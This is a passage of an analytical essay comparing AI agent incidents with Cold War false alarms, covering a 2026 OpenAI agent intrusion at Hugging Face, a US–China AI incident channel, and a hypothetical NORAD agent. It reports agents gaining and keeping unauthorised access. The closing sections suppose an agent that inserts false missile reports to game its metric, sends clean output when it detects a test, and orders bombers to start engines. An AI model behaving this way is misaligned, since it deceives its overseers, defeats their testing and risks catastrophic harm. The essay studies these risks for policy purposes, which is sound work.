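Officers could end a false alarm by showing that there was no attack. But after an AI agent breaks into a computer, a careful check will confirm that the intrusion is real. Investigators must then find out who was responsible and why, which usually takes longer. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, describes how OpenAI learned that it was responsible for one such intrusion when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen passwords and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

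The better Cold War comparisons for misaligned AI are the U-2 over Siberia and Korean Air Lines Flight 007. Both aircraft really were in Soviet airspace and Soviet commanders had to guess why, so confirming that the radar worked would not have made anyone safer.

Waiting for more evidence may also be less safe with an AI agent than it was in September 1983, when radars could soon have shown whether missiles were coming. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's staff let their test continue, and the agents kept their unauthorised access to the internal service for another eight days. If a system gains access or hides evidence during an investigation, the investigators may know less about it later.

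But the decision in 1983 was whether to fire missiles, and in June 2026 it was only whether to stop a test. If ignoring a real breakout would be 99 times as harmful as stopping a test for nothing, staff should stop the test whenever the chance of a real breakout is above 1 per cent, so very weak evidence is enough. Retaliating against another country for an intrusion still requires strong evidence, and waiting for it is as sensible as it was in 1983.

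If an AI system ran part of a country's air defences, turning it off during a crisis could leave the country exposed just when its leaders expected an attack. A mistaken shutdown would then do serious harm, so commanders would have a reason to leave the system running even if its behaviour seemed suspicious.

### The American–Chinese incident channel

If an AI agent from one country caused damage in another, the two governments would need a way to talk quickly. After President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, according to the Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). China confirmed the agreement in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The governments had just held their first dialogue on AI as part of their trade talks, the Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue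 on AI* (2026) reports.

The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents specified which events Washington and Moscow had to report, but Washington and Beijing have published no such list for AI. Experts interviewed by VOA differed on which incidents would be reported. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected reports when an AI agent gained unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected them only after serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. The Hugging Face intrusion would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's.

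Triolo added that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. This problem hardly arose in 1971, because governments owned the weapons. Even a strict reporting law would have done little before 20 July 2026, since OpenAI didn't know until then that its agents had caused the intrusion.

In one respect, a channel for warnings suits AI accidents better than it suited the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. Officers identified those alarms as false within minutes, while the intrusion at Hugging Face went on for days, which would have left time for a warning if anyone had known whom to warn.

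The channel seems to have made little progress since September. On 10 November, Bessent was still describing it as something the governments were establishing, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese outlet UDN, said the next round of the dialogue would take place on 27 November, but it isn't clear that it did. In early December, the Free Press Journal, relaying the South China Morning Post, described the status of both the dialogue and the channel as unclear. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, was still urging the two governments to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which incidents to report.

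China's account of the November summit in Shenzhen included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but the meeting came days after Washington tightened its chip restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

A channel can also close when governments need it most. Beijing suspended a hotline with Washington in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House visited Taiwan, and contacts remained limited even after the two sides agreed to restore it. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that defence officials from both countries began separate talks on crisis communication in November 2026. Triolo thinks an AI channel could stay useful during tension if both sides trusted it to protect sensitive information.

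### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a normal technology, comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect it to spread slowly into dangerous uses, which would leave time for audits, fail-safes and ordinary regulation. On this view, most AI accidents would stay local, as most industrial accidents do. In December, Gong similarly called AI a human-built engineering system and pointed to civil aviation, which keeps innovating under strict safety rules.

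The July intrusion fits this view fairly well. It affected a few companies, and nobody is known to have been hurt. Hugging Face had cancelled the stolen passwords before OpenAI called, which is what a competent company would do after any break-in.

But the chip that failed in 1980 was also a normal technology, and its failure mattered because people had connected it to the command posts of a nuclear force. Perrow's normal accidents also come from connections between parts, none of which need to be exotic. Civil aviation has an excellent safety record, but in 1983 an ordinary autopilot error led to 269 deaths and a serious quarrel between the superpowers. The error had these consequences because of the flight's route and the political situation, which had nothing to do with how advanced the autopilot was.

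Whether AI accidents stay local will depend partly on what people connect AI to and which governments are watching when something goes wrong. A few more years of harmless accidents would strengthen Narayanan and Kapoor's case, especially if some of those accidents crossed from one rival country into another during a tense period.

### June 1980 with an agent in place of the chip

If NORAD had used an AI agent to run its lines to the other command posts, and its developers had scored it on how quickly the posts acknowledged its messages, the agent could have learned that officers answer fastest when a message reports missiles. It could then have started adding false missile reports to its messages without having the goal of starting a war.

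Suppose a misaligned AI agent, rather than a faulty chip, had caused the false alarm at Strategic Air Command (SAC) on 3 June 1980, and that the agent couldn't alter the sensor data. The first few minutes would go as they did in 1980. At 02:25 SAC's display would show 2 missiles, then 200, and NORAD would report that no sensor had detected anything. Comparing the display with the sensors would expose the false alarm as well as it did when the cause was a chip.

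A fault in a misaligned AI would be harder to find and fix than NORAD's faulty chip. The chip produced random numbers that differed from post to post. An agent that learned from the officers' replies might discover that conflicting numbers made them suspicious, and report the same plausible attack to every post. If the agent could recognise a test, it might send only zeros, indicating no missiles, while NORAD's engineers tried to reproduce the error. The engineers might then put the agent back into service.

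Now suppose the agent can also send routine instructions, and has found that crews already sitting in their aircraft acknowledge messages sooner. It tells crews at several bases to start their engines. Checking the sensors would not help this time, because nobody has reported a missile and the bombers really are preparing to take off. Officers could cancel the instruction by telephone, and the crews would still need a valid order to attack. Outside a crisis, the likely result would be some embarrassment and another complaint from Moscow.

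In a crisis like that of October 1962, Soviet observers might detect the bombers' engines running before SAC had stopped them. Washington could truthfully explain that a computer program had given the instruction by mistake, but a government preparing an attack might say the same, and the Americans could prove it only by revealing how their command network operated. They would also have to disconnect the agent, and the lines it ran might go dead until someone replaced it. That could cause another alert, since SAC told its bomber crews to start their engines when its lines went dead in November 1961.
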